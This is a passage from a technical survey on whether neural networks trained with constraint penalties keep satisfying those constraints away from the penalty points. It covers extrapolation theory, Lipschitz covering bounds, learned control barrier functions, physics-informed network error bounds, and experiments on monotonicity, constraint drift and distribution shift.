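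Linear extrapolation can preserve some constraints and break others. Suppose the lender's network becomes linear in income, with a positive slope, beyond the highest income in its data. The score keeps rising with income, so monotonicity holds at every higher income. But if scores must lie between 300 and 850, the network will eventually break the upper limit, because a straight line stays between two bounds only if its slope is exactly zero. If the slope is negative, monotonicity fails, and the drop in score between two incomes grows with the difference between them. The penalty at points inside the data influences this slope, but no term in the loss penalises violations further out.

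Xu and colleagues also show that if the true relationship is linear and the training data extend in every direction from the origin, the network converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows. It then satisfies every constraint that the true function satisfies. In the idealised setting, 2d examples are enough for d inputs if there is one in each of d perpendicular directions and one opposite each of them. Finitely many points can therefore determine a network's behaviour over an infinite region, provided that the training method and the task narrow down the possible functions far enough.

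The conditions are demanding. In the experiments, errors outside the data were much larger when one input never varied in training, or when some inputs took only negative values. Networks also failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots, even when the data covered all directions. Networks built instead from tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function. In general, a network extrapolated well when the shape of its units resembled that of the target function.

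### Constants far from the data

A different pattern appears when inputs have many dimensions. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on unfamiliar images and text often move towards a constant close to the best prediction a network could make without using the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training data. For a network trained to predict a number with squared error, it is the average label.

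They tested networks on eight datasets with shifts such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in another country. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could distinguish them, the closer the original network's predictions tended to be to the constant.

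Their explanation is that training tunes each layer to a few directions that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with these directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input, which together produce something close to the best constant.

This is consistent with the result on straight lines, because the two results concern different ways of being far from the data. Xu and colleagues let the size of the input grow without limit, while Kang and colleagues, in their theory, keep the size bounded and change the direction. For example, rotating a digit makes it unfamiliar but leaves its pixels in the same range of brightness. For a ReLU network without biases, multiplying an input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, so even a weak response to an unfamiliar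 direction would grow if the input kept growing.

A constant output satisfies some constraints automatically. If it is the average of the training labels, and those all lie between 300 and 850, it also lies in that range. Changing an applicant's gender cannot change an output that is the same for everyone. Monotonicity in income also holds among applicants who all receive the same score, because the rule only forbids giving the higher earner a lower score.

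A constraint that the score must not fall as income rises can fail between an applicant who resembles the training data and one who doesn't. Suppose that applicant a earns 200,000 dollars and scores 790, while applicant b is identical but earns 5 million, far more than anyone in the data. If b's score reverts to the average of 680, the richer applicant gets the lower score, which violates the constraint.

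A constant also breaks rules that require the output to respond to the input. A grid's generators must produce more when demand rises, and a single fixed output cannot match every level of demand. An average of valid answers may also be invalid. For example, if exactly one of ten digits must apply and the classes are equally frequent, the constant prediction gives each digit a probability of 0.1. Under semantic loss, which treats the labels as independent, the chance that exactly one applies is only 0.39. A constant does satisfy the friction and heat equations, which made the staircases possible, so a network can meet a constraint in this way while its predictions are useless.

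The choice of loss can make the constant that a network reverts to safer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to choose one of ten classes or abstain, with a reward of 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. One type of network predicted the reward of each option. The best prediction that ignores the image is −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to these values abstains. Networks of this type abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar. A standard classifier trained to predict the correct class almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

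None of this is a guarantee. Kang and colleagues measured average distances over whole datasets, so individual predictions may have behaved differently. They also report exceptions. When they altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant. When they added specks of random noise to photographs of faces, a network that estimated age predicted higher ages, perhaps because the specks resembled wrinkles. They say they cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

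### When a finite set of points is enough

A finite set of points can guarantee a constraint over a whole region if the network satisfies it with some margin at each point and cannot change too fast in between. Write the constraint as g(x) ≥ 0, where g measures how comfortably the network satisfies it at x. For the rule f(x) ≤ 1, g(x) is 1 − f(x). Suppose that g is at least m at a penalty point z, and that g has Lipschitz constant L, so that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

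g(x) ≥ m − L · (distance from x to z),

which is at least zero whenever x lies within m/L of z. If every input in the region is within m/L of some penalty point, the constraint holds throughout.

With a margin m = 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant L = 2, the constraint must hold within a distance of 0.05 of each training point. On the interval from 0 to 1, ten points suffice, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If distance means the largest difference in any single input, covering the unit cube takes 10 points along each axis, or 10^d points in d dimensions. That is 100 points for two inputs, 1,000 for three and a million for six. Halving the margin or doubling the Lipschitz constant multiplies the number by 2^d. Random sampling usually needs more points, because it leaves some gaps wider than others.

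The sine function fails this test, as it should. The constraint is on its slope, which has a margin of 2π at each integer and a Lipschitz constant of (2π)². The constraint is therefore guaranteed only within 1/(2π), or about 0.16, of each integer, while the midpoint between two integers is 0.5 away. For sin(2πNx) with training points 1/N apart, the guaranteed distance and the gaps between points both shrink by a factor of N, so the guarantee still does not cover the whole line. Adding points extends the guarantee to the whole line only if the function does not become steeper at the same time.

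An ordinary constraint loss enforces no margin, because it is already zero when g reaches zero. A developer who wants to use the covering argument can penalise max(0, m − g(x)) instead, which is zero only when the margin is at least m. Rescaling the network's output does not help, because multiplying g by 10 multiplies both m and L by 10 and leaves the guaranteed distance unchanged.

An equality constraint can't be enforced with a margin, because its left-hand side must be exactly zero. The same reasoning can still bound the violation. If the violation is at most 0.01 at every collocation point, changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no input is more than 0.05 from a collocation point, then the violation is at most 0.11 anywhere.

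The argument also requires a reliable value for L. Measuring slopes at a sample of inputs is not enough, because the network could be steeper between them. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, which limit how much each layer can stretch differences between inputs, gives an upper bound on L for common activation functions, but this bound is often far too large. If it overstates L tenfold, the grid needs ten times as many points along each axis.

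### Sampled barrier functions

Engineers have applied this argument to robots, vehicles and aircraft. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state of a machine, and the states where h ≥ 0 are certified as safe. In every state of the region, some control action must keep h from falling faster than a permitted rate, which is zero at the boundary, where h = 0. A machine that starts in a certified state and always takes such actions stays in the certified states. A low violation rate is not enough, because the machine could leave the certified states through a single gap where no such action exists.

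Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, learn h from recorded states in which an expert controlled the machine safely. They require h to be at least γ_safe at recorded states well inside the region, and at most −γ_unsafe on a layer of sampled states surrounding it. The expert's action at each recorded state must also satisfy the limit on how fast h may fall, with a margin of γ_dyn. Suppose every state in the region lies within ε of a recorded one, and ε is no larger than each of these three margins divided by the matching Lipschitz constant. Then the expert's action at the nearest recorded state also satisfies the limit at the states around it, and they prove that h is a valid barrier function for the whole region.

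For neural networks, Robey and colleagues turn the three conditions into constraint losses with margins, such as max(0, γ_safe − h(x)), and add a ridge penalty. Minimising this loss does not by itself establish the conclusion, so the developer must then check that the margins hold, estimate the Lipschitz constants and, if necessary, adjust the settings and retrain.

With larger margins, the function h has to drop further between the recorded states and the surrounding layer, from γ_safe to −γ_unsafe. If it must do so over a short distance, its Lipschitz constant has to be large. The researchers therefore leave a buffer zone near the boundary, where h may take intermediate values, but this makes the certified region smaller.

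They checked the theorem's conditions on a problem with two state variables, using a model made of 200 random cosine waves in place of a neural network. Every state in the region was within 0.01666 of a recorded state, and γ_dyn was 0.01, so the rate condition allowed a Lipschitz constant of up to 0.6. The conditions held at every sample, but the check has a small gap. It used the steepness of each function at the sampled state as its local Lipschitz constant, whereas the theorem requires a bound on the steepness throughout the surrounding ball. In simulations, the controller also steered the system back to safety from starting points well outside the region covered by the proof.

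The number of samples grows as (r/ε)^d, where r is the diameter of the region. In the planar example r/ε is about 56, which gives roughly 3,000 samples. At the same ratio, the paper's other problem, avoiding collisions between two aircraft, would require about 31 billion because it has six state variables. Robey and colleagues point out that the expert's demonstrations narrow the region to the useful part of the space, which reduces r but not the exponent d. They also knew of no general method for bounding the Lipschitz constant of a neural network's gradient except by sampling after training. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020), which extends the approach to systems with sudden jumps, also warns that the Lipschitz limits may be difficult to enforce during training, and uses a loss without them for deep networks.

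Later work reduces the number of samples needed in different ways. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides the region into segments and gives each its own sample spacing, so only the segments that need dense samples get them. When the samples are random, the conclusion holds with a confidence of at least (1 − θ)^q, where q is the number of segments and θ is the risk of failure in each. With ten segments and a 1% risk in each, this lower bound is about 90%. One of the paper's bounds still increases exponentially with the number of state variables.

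*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) removes the uncertainty about the Lipschitz constant L by building the network from layers that fix it in advance. The network represents a control Lyapunov function, which shows that a controller can bring a machine to rest at a target state. A branch-and-bound search then checks the conditions over the region, repeatedly subdividing it where a coarse check is inconclusive, which concentrates the work where the margin is small. The check has to exclude a small ball around the target, because the function is zero at the target and the margin shrinks to zero close to it.

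*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss on whole sets of states instead of individual points, so once training converges, the barrier function is valid without a separate verification step. An earlier tool, FOSSIL, often needs many rounds of training and verification, each with up to 1,000 training passes. The evidence for the new method comes from three benchmark systems, and the two with nonlinear dynamics required deeper networks.

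### Error bounds for physics-informed networks

The covering argument limits the worst violation. For physics-informed networks, researchers more often want to know how far the network is from the true solution on average. Mishra and Molinaro (2020), in *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)*, prove a bound of the form

error ≤ A · (training error) + A · B^(1/p) · N^(−α/p).

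The training error is the average violation at the N collocation points, and p is the power used in the averages, usually 2. A measures the stability of the equation, meaning how far a function that violates the equation only slightly can be from the true solution. B measures how hard it is to estimate the average violation accurately from a sample, and grows when the violation varies sharply. The exponent α depends on how the developer chooses the points.

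The proof first uses stability to bound the error by A times the average violation over the whole domain. It then uses the theory of numerical integration to bound the difference between that average and the average over the collocation points. Mishra and Molinaro recommend regular grids for up to about four dimensions, evenly scattered sequences of points for up to about twenty, and random points beyond that. For random points, α is 1/2 in any dimension, so with p = 2 the second term shrinks as N^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many points.

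This partly avoids the need for exponentially many points to cover the domain, because an average is easier to estimate than a maximum. But A and B depend on the trained network, which depends on the points, and B may grow with N. Doumèche and colleagues therefore object that the bound need not tend to zero as the number of points increases. In their staircase example, the training error vanishes while the violation between the points becomes sharper. B is then unbounded, so the inequality still holds but provides no assurance.

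When the training points are random, the usual formulas for random samples don't directly apply, because they assume the points are independent of the network, and training has fitted the network to those points. Mishra and Molinaro therefore draw a second set of points that are not used in training. Their bound is the sum of the training error, the gap between the average violations on the two sets, and a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of N. Each term is averaged over many possible training sets, so the result describes the training procedure more than any single network. A staircase with jumps wide enough for some of the new points to land on them would produce a large gap. If the jumps are so narrow that the new points miss them too, the measured gap stays small, and the bound accounts for the violation only through the sampling error, which depends on how much the violation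 varies over the whole domain.

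## Experiments that change where the penalty is applied

A network can satisfy a constraint at every penalty point and break it elsewhere, but we cannot tell from theory how often trained networks do this. One way to find out is to train the same network several times with the same penalty, changing only the penalty points between runs, and measure the violation rate in different parts of the input space. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) did this for monotonicity in *Monotonicity Regularization*.

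### The same penalty in three places

Their penalty is the average, over inputs x drawn from a distribution D, of

Σᵢ max(0, −∂f/∂xᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the features that should never lower the output. It adds up the squares of the negative slopes and ignores the positive ones. Monteiro and colleagues compared three choices of D:

- **Training points.** Each training step computes the penalty on the same batch of 256 labelled examples that it uses for the prediction loss. Gupta and colleagues had placed their penalty in this way.
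- **Random points.** Each step draws 1,024 new points uniformly from the whole input region, as Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, had done.
- **Mixtures.** Each step adds 256 random points to the batch, picks 1,024 pairs from the combined set, and takes a random point on the line between the two members of each pair. About half of the pairs join a training example to a random point. The rest are split evenly between pairs of examples and pairs of random points.

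Monteiro and colleagues trained a three-layer network 20 times for each type of penalty on each of three datasets, with a penalty weight of 10,000. COMPAS has 13 input features, 4 of them constrained. Loan Lending Club, a set of loan records, has 33, with 11 constrained. Blog Feedback, used to predict how many comments a blog post will receive, has 280, with 8 constrained.

They counted an input as a violation if the slope was negative for even one constrained feature. This test is strict, because if the slopes of 11 features were positive or negative at random, 99.95% of inputs would fail it. The table gives the average violation rates, in per cent, on 10,000 uniformly random points and on the test data.

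| Penalty points | COMPAS, random | COMPAS, test | Loans, random | Loans, test | Blogs, random | Blogs, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.45 | 92.84 | 99.11 | 100.00 | 76.17 | 76.29 |
| Training | 6.41 | 0.00 | 14.47 | 0.04 | 3.86 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.01 | 2.16 | 0.00 | 6.94 | 0.05 | 78.99 |
| Mixtures | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

When the penalty was applied to training points, the constraint held almost as well on test data from the same distribution, where the violation rate was never more than 0.03 percentage points above the rate on the training data. The rate was much higher on random points, but still lower than for networks without a penalty, by a factor of about 9 on COMPAS, 7 on the loans and 20 on the blogs. The penalty therefore had a large effect even far from the data, but not a dependable one. For the loans, the 95% confidence interval for the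 average violation rate on random points runs from 7% to 22%, and individual networks must have varied even more.

The penalty on random points gave the opposite pattern. Its benefit carried over fairly well to real data on COMPAS, less well on the loans, and not at all on the blogs, where the violation rate on test data was about as high as without the penalty. A developer who tested that network only on random points would have measured a violation rate of 0.05%, but it broke the constraint on almost four out of five real blog posts. Mixtures kept the rate at 0.02% or below everywhere.

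Prediction accuracy did not reveal these differences. On COMPAS, test accuracy was between 68.0% and 68.5% for every type of training. On the loans, each penalty raised the typical prediction error by 3% to 4%. On the blogs, the network trained with the penalty on random points broke the constraint on most real posts, yet its error was slightly lower than that of the network trained with the penalty on mixtures (0.139 against 0.143). This is a reason for caution about studies that judge a constraint loss by its effect on predictions. In *DIM*, for example, Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025) propose a monotonicity penalty computed only on training batches and evaluate it mainly by prediction error.

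The comparison's one flaw is that the penalty on training points used 256 points at each step, while the penalties on mixtures and random points used 1,024. The larger number could explain some of the advantage of mixtures over training points, but not why 1,024 random points worked so much worse on real data than 256 training examples.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this setting, because the experiments used small networks and tabular data, and monotonicity was the only constraint. A point halfway between a loan record and random numbers is still more or less a possible loan record, but a point halfway between a photograph and noise may not be an input the constraint was meant to cover.

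The violation rates also come from samples, so they put no limit on the worst-case violation. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS with a monotonicity penalty and found a person for whom checking one feature at a time missed a violation. Varying any one of the four constrained features alone moved the prediction in the right direction, yet lowering several of them together raised it, which the constraint forbids.

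### Why random points miss the data

Liu and colleagues argue that training takes thousands of steps, each with new random points, so together the points "can well cover the input domain". Monteiro and colleagues object that this fails when there are many features, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its surface.

Take a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Shrinking it to radius r multiplies its volume by rⁿ, so the share of the volume that lies further than r from the centre is

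1 − rⁿ.

For r = 0.9, the outer shell contains 19% of a disc in two dimensions, 75% of the ball in 13 dimensions (the number of features in COMPAS) and 97% in 33 dimensions. In 280 dimensions it contains all but about one part in 6.5 trillion. The same formula applies to a box, the usual shape when each feature has its own range: the share of an n-dimensional box that lies outside a central box 90% as wide in every direction is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

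It matters that random points lie near the surface because real data fill only a small part of the region, and a random point has to match them in every feature at once. If real blog posts used 90% of the possible range of each feature, a random point would fall inside that range for all 280 features with a probability of 0.9²⁸⁰, the same one in 6.5 trillion. Features in real data also depend on one another, which makes a realistic combination even rarer.

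More training steps do not solve this. In 10,000 steps, training computes the penalty at about 10 million random points. Halving the range of every feature divides the 13-feature input space of COMPAS into 8,192 boxes, with about 1,250 points in each. The 33 features of the loan data give 8.6 billion boxes, more than 99.8% of which contain no point. The 280 features of the blog data give about 2 × 10⁸⁴ boxes. The violation rates on test data rise in the same order, from 2.16% to 6.94% to 78.99%, although the datasets also differ in other ways. Liu and colleagues verified each network after training and raised the penalty weight if it failed, so they did not rely on coverage alone.

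Points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional ball almost never land within half the radius of the centre. Mixing solves this problem by moving each point a random fraction of the way to the centre. Its distance from the centre is then almost equally likely to be any value between zero and the radius, so about half the points lie within half the radius. In the experiment, the points move towards training examples instead of the centre, so the penalty points fill the space between the data and the edges of the region.

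### Data from a shifted distribution

Random points are an extreme test because most of them look nothing like real inputs. Monteiro and colleagues also tested a milder shift, using artificial data with 100 to 500 features, a fifth of them constrained. They generated each input by multiplying a shorter list of random numbers by a fixed matrix, so the data lay in a lower-dimensional subspace of the input space. For the shifted data, they used a blend of 20% of the old matrix and 80% of a new one, which moved the data to a different subspace. Every matrix entry was between 0 and 1, so most of the variation in both sets came from all features rising and falling together. This limits the size of the shift.

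The table gives the violation rates on the shifted data, in per cent, averaged over 20 runs.

| Penalty points | 100 features | 200 features | 400 features | 500 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99 | 94.96 | 96.56 | 90.01 |
| Training | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 5.57 |
| Random | 3.49 | 4.62 | 11.36 | 19.90 |
| Mixtures | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

With up to 400 features, the penalty on training points did as well as the mixtures. The shift made prediction errors 10 to 15 times larger for every type of network, but the networks still almost always satisfied the constraint on the shifted data.

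At 500 features, the violation rate for the penalty on training points jumped to 5.57%. Monteiro and colleagues read this as a problem that grows with dimension, but the evidence for a trend is weak. The first three rates did not rise steadily, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for this test, so a few bad runs could have produced the 5.57%. The number of constrained features also rose from 20 to 100, which gave each input five times as many chances to violate a constraint. The violation rate for the penalty on random points rose at every step, which is clearer evidence of a trend.

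*Deep neural networks for choice analysis* (2024) tested a penalty on training points using real travel data that shifted between training and testing. Its networks predict whether a person will drive, take public transport, or walk or cycle. The penalty discourages violations of the rule that people should become less likely to choose an option as its cost rises. The researchers sorted 10,000 London trips by driving cost, trained on the cheapest 80% and tested on the most expensive 20%. The network violated the rule on 81.5% of the expensive trips without the penalty and on 2.1% with it. When the trips were split at random instead, the rates were 5.0% and 0.6%.

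The study calls the improvement on expensive trips an extreme case. Its rule also counts a flat response to cost as a violation, so some of the 81.5% may come from a network whose output stopped responding to cost outside its training range, rather than one that responded in the wrong direction. Even so, the penalty clearly had an effect at costs where it was never computed during training.

Tan (2026) reports a much less favourable result in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*. Tan trained networks to score risk from a history of 24 exposures, such as how much of a credit limit a borrower has used over time. A higher exposure at any time should never lower the score. Tan applied the penalty to sampled pairs of histories in which one was at least as high as the other at every time. On one task, this reduced the violation rate on random pairs from 9.5–13.7%,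 depending on the network, to 6.3–6.7%. On another, where the risk depended on a threshold, the rate fell from 31.9–40.5% to just under 29%. A search for the worst pairs found violations in 25% to 48% of attempts.

These rates are high even on random pairs, so the penalty may have been too weak to enforce the constraint anywhere. Tan used a weight of 1 and notes that heavier weights would reduce violations but also lower accuracy somewhat. Monteiro and colleagues used a weight of 10,000, but they penalised slopes instead of pairs, so the two weights are not directly comparable. We can therefore learn little from Tan's results about how a constraint generalises once a network satisfies it at the penalty points.

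### Constraint drift

A network can also stop satisfying a constraint even at the points where the penalty is applied. Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) call this "constraint drift" in *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*. It happens because a penalty has no gradient where the constraint already holds.

Suppose the slope at a penalty point must not be negative and is now 0.01. The penalty is zero, so only the prediction loss has a gradient. If nearby labels are noisy, fitting them might lower the slope by 0.003 at each training step. After four steps the slope is −0.002, and the penalty becomes positive and pushes it back up. The slope can cross zero many times, and the finished network may violate the constraint simply because training stopped while the slope was negative. The dual method has the same weakness, since the weight on a constraint falls to zero while the network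 satisfies it.

Liu and colleagues had noticed a similar problem. With their original penalty, the lowest slope in the region always ended up slightly below zero, so they added a small positive constant to the formula.

Wiedemann and colleagues propose a different remedy, a second network called a neural slack variable. Its output s(x) is always positive, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the average of

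(slope of f at x − s(x))².

As the slope of the main network approaches s(x), it becomes positive as well. The second network is too small to match the slope exactly, so some difference remains, and its gradient keeps the slope from drifting after the constraint has been met. If the second network could represent every positive function, it would match the slope exactly wherever the slope was already positive. The difference there would be zero, and the method would become an ordinary squared penalty.

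The experiment tested the method on 100 noisy measurements of a curve that falls slightly in the middle, so the data conflicted with the constraint. The constraint losses used 200 evenly spaced points, and the check used 10,000. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| Method | Violation rate | Largest breach | Runs without a violation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24% | 1.2 | 0 | 0.078 |
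| Penalty | 0.60% | 0.0003 | 2 | 0.092 |
| Dual method | 2.0% | 0.0017 | 2 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.48% | 0.0002 | 73 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.096 |
| Monotonic architecture | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.085 |

The penalty succeeded in only 2 of 100 runs, but its breaches were tiny. On average, the largest was nearly 4,000 times smaller than without a constraint. The penalty required a margin of only one millionth, and a wider margin might have prevented many of these breaches. The neural slack variable prevented all of them but had the highest prediction error in the table. An architecture that cannot violate the constraint was more accurate and trained faster.

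To test whether the prediction loss causes drift, Wiedemann and colleagues used a task without one, in which a network learns a barrier function from the constraints alone. An ordinary penalty satisfied the constraints within about 2,000 steps. The parameters then stopped changing, since there was no other loss to move them. This supports the view that the prediction loss causes drift, although both the task and the network differed from those in the first test. The neural slack variable did worse here. One type of second network failed at every size, and another succeeded in all five runs only at three intermediate sizes.

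### Violations between penalty points

In theory, a network can satisfy a sampled constraint on a grid and break it in between, and the same study contains an example. Wiedemann and colleagues repeated the monotonicity test with a main network built from sine units, which can represent rapid oscillations. In the run they show in detail, the penalty on the 200 grid points became small, but violations remained between them. Over ten runs, the violation rate averaged 1.6% and the largest violation averaged 0.38, more than a thousand times the ordinary network's average. So gradient descent can find such functions when the network represents them easily.

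The neural slack variable method produced no violations in any of the ten runs. Its second network, which had the same design as the main one, could match a smooth slope more easily than one with narrow dips, because taking the slope of a function amplifies its rapid oscillations. Training therefore favoured smooth slopes. The method's prediction error was 0.071, lower than the monotonic architecture's 0.081.

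A larger test used prices of options on the Nasdaq-100 share index. One network described the prices on 251 days, using a code of 32 numbers for each day. The constraints ruled out arbitrage, meaning prices that would allow a riskless profit. With an ordinary penalty, the violation rate was 0.056% for the codes of the 251 days, 0.033% for blends of two codes, and 0.049% for new codes drawn at random. The constraint held about as well for new codes as for those used in training, though the new codes came from a distribution fitted to the old ones. With the neural slack variable, the check found no violations in any group, and the network also fitted the prices more closely.

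The advantage shrank as the number of inputs grew. In another test the network had to be convex, meaning its output never bends downwards in any direction. Each training step used 10,000 new penalty points, and the check used 10 million. With an ordinary penalty, the violation rate rose from 0.033% for two inputs to 0.60% for five. The neural slack variable had no violations for two inputs, but for five its rate was about 0.01%, with an average largest breach of 0.075. All of its runs with four or five inputs had violations. Wiedemann and colleagues attribute the increase to the widening gaps between the points. Because their method cannot certify the constraint in those gaps, they still recommend architectures that guarantee it, where a suitable one exists.

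## Experiments that change the test inputs

A developer usually has to choose the penalty points before knowing exactly which inputs the network will receive in use. Researchers study the effect of this mismatch by training a network once and testing it on inputs that differ from the training inputs in a known way. Networks trained with a penalty on the training points still satisfied monotonicity on almost all of Monteiro and colleagues' shifted data. Some other constraints have failed on most of the shifted inputs.

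### Safety certificates for control systems

Gusts of wind keep pushing a hovering drone away from the position it is meant to hold. Its engineers would like to know a region around that position that the drone will never leave once it is inside, as long as the wind stays below a given strength. In the simplest models, the machine's state x changes at the rate

x′ = Ax + Bw,

where A describes how the machine returns to rest, w is the disturbance, whose size is at most 1, and B describes how strongly the disturbance acts. The region is an ellipse, the set of states with xᵀPx ≤ 1, and the matrix P serves as the certificate. P is valid if it satisfies a linear matrix inequality, which here means that a larger matrix built from A, B and P has no positive eigenvalue.

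A numerical solver can find a valid P for one system at a time. Tang, Goertzen and Azizan (2026), in *LMI-Net*, trained a small network to do this faster, taking A and B as input and returning P. The first version has only a soft constraint. Its loss is lower for smaller ellipses, which are more informative, and includes a penalty based on the worst eigenvalue. Most constraint losses stop at zero once the constraint holds, but this penalty keeps falling as the margin widens, so a wide margin on one system can offset a violation on another.

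The researchers tested the network on two shifts from the training inputs. In training, the systems returned to rest at rates between 0.5 and 5. The first shift used slower systems, with rates between 0.05 and 0.5. The second kept the original rates but used disturbances that were typically three times as strong.

A system with one state variable shows why both shifts are demanding. Suppose the state returns to rest at rate λ while a disturbance pushes it with strength up to b. At the edge of an interval from −r to r, the pull back towards the centre is λr, so the state can't escape if λr ≥ b. With λ = 1 and b = 1, r must be at least 1. This minimum rises to 10 if λ falls to 0.1, or to 3 if b rises to 3 instead. A network that keeps predicting regions of the size it learned in training will make them too small. The preference for small ellipses makes this worse because it pushes the predictions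 towards the edge of what the constraint allows.

The table gives the violation rates in per cent. The other version of the network, LMI-Net, has the same design and penalty, plus a final layer that repeatedly adjusts the output towards a valid P. The number of adjustments can be changed after training.

| Model | Training data | Slower systems | Stronger disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft constraint | 12.0 | 94.4 | 77.7 |
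| LMI-Net, 500 iterations | 12.9 | 2.8 | 26.0 |
| LMI-Net, 1,000 iterations | 4.9 | 1.4 | 12.7 |
| LMI-Net, 2,000 iterations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| LMI-Net, 3,000 iterations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| LMI-Net, 4,000 iterations | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The soft model broke the constraint on about one in eight training systems and on almost every slower system. None of the slower systems has a rate that occurred in training, but about a quarter of the systems with stronger disturbances have both entries of B between −2 and 2, a range that covers 91% of the training systems. The soft model satisfied the constraint on 22.3% of the systems with stronger disturbances, as one would expect if it succeeded mainly on the familiar ones, though Tang and colleagues did not break the results down this way.

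With 500 iterations, the number used in training, LMI-Net did slightly worse than the soft model on the training data and far better on both shifted sets. It did better on the slower systems than on the training systems, while the soft model did worse on them. At 4,000 iterations, LMI-Net matched the solver on all three sets and was still 9 to 35 times faster.

In a second task, the network had to design the controller as well as the ellipse. The shifted systems all had one unstable direction, in which the machine moves away from rest unless the controller stops it, and the instability was often stronger than in training. The soft model's violation rate was 46.6% on the training systems and 79.2% on the shifted ones, so the shift explains only part of the second figure. The share of its controllers that left the machine unstable rose much more, from 3.2% to 56.7%.

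LMI-Net's controllers were all stable from 1,000 iterations onwards, but even at 4,000 iterations 3.4% of its outputs on the shifted systems violated the matrix inequality. The layer's output is proven to approach a valid one as the number of iterations grows, so an output taken after finitely many iterations can still violate the inequality. Tang and colleagues count any positive eigenvalue as a violation, however small, so the remaining violations may be slight.

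### Physics-informed networks at later times

The most natural way to shift the test inputs of a physics-informed network is to move them later in time. In *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023) trained networks on four equations with collocation points between time 0 and 0.5, then tested them up to time 1. They measured the predicted solution's error and its residual, the amount by which it violates the equation.

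Inside the training period, the error and the residual were both close to zero for all four equations. Past time 0.5, both grew exponentially for all four, but the starting values and growth rates differed widely between equations. At time 1, the predictions were still almost perfect for a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation, but they were badly wrong for Burgers' equation and the Allen–Cahn equation, which describes how two phases of a material separate. On Burgers' equation, the average relative error rose from 0.3% inside the training period to 53% outside it, and the average residual rose from 0.0082 to 1.1964, a factor of about 146.

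Once the network fitted the training period well, using a larger network, adding collocation points inside that period or training for longer did not change this. That agrees with the theory of extrapolation, since none of these changes adds a penalty at later times.

Fesser and colleagues trace the difference between the equations to their Fourier spectra. At any moment, the solution is a curve in space, and one can write it as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The spectrum records how much of each frequency the curve contains. The solution of their diffusion equation is

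u(x, t) = e^(−t) sin(πx),

a single wave that keeps its shape and shrinks. The solution of Burgers' equation also starts as a single wave, but it steepens until it drops almost vertically in the middle, and a steep drop contains many frequencies that were weak or absent at the start. The networks coped with waves that shrank and failed when the mixture of frequencies changed.

Earlier researchers had suspected that high frequencies cause extrapolation to fail. Fesser and colleagues built equations whose solutions contain up to 20 waves, all shrinking at the same rate, and found that a large enough network still extrapolated well. Networks designed to represent high frequencies also did no better than the standard network on Burgers' equation, with errors between 54% and 80%. These results are good evidence against the earlier explanation. The evidence that changes in the spectrum are responsible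 is weaker, because the researchers never varied the amount of change while holding everything else fixed. With two equations on each side of the comparison, some other difference could be responsible. The diagnosis is also hard to use in advance, because it depends on the solution at later times, which the network is supposed to predict.

In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) later found smaller errors. They also trained on the first half of the period, and tested on the last fifth. Their standard network had an error of 9% on a version of Burgers' equation with even steeper solutions. They built the starting and edge values into the network. They also stopped training according to its error between times 0.5 and 0.8, which in effect selected for good extrapolation.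 The set-up can therefore matter more than Fesser and colleagues' experiments suggest. Errors still tended to grow with time.

They then retrained only the last layer, on 80 collocation points between 0.5 and 0.8 where the residual was highest. Together with a more flexible activation function, this cut the error on the last fifth from 20% to 12% for Allen–Cahn, from 15% to 8% for the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and from 9% to 6% for Burgers'. With the standard activation function, the extra points reduced the errors only to 17%, 13% and 8%. Applying the penalty closer to the test inputs helped, but much of the improvement came from the more flexible activation function.

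Fesser and colleagues tried a different remedy. They first trained a network on several Burgers' equations with different viscosities, then adapted its last layer to a new equation. When the first stage covered the later times, the error at those times fell by 82%. When it didn't, the error still fell by 51%, but the fit inside the training period got worse.

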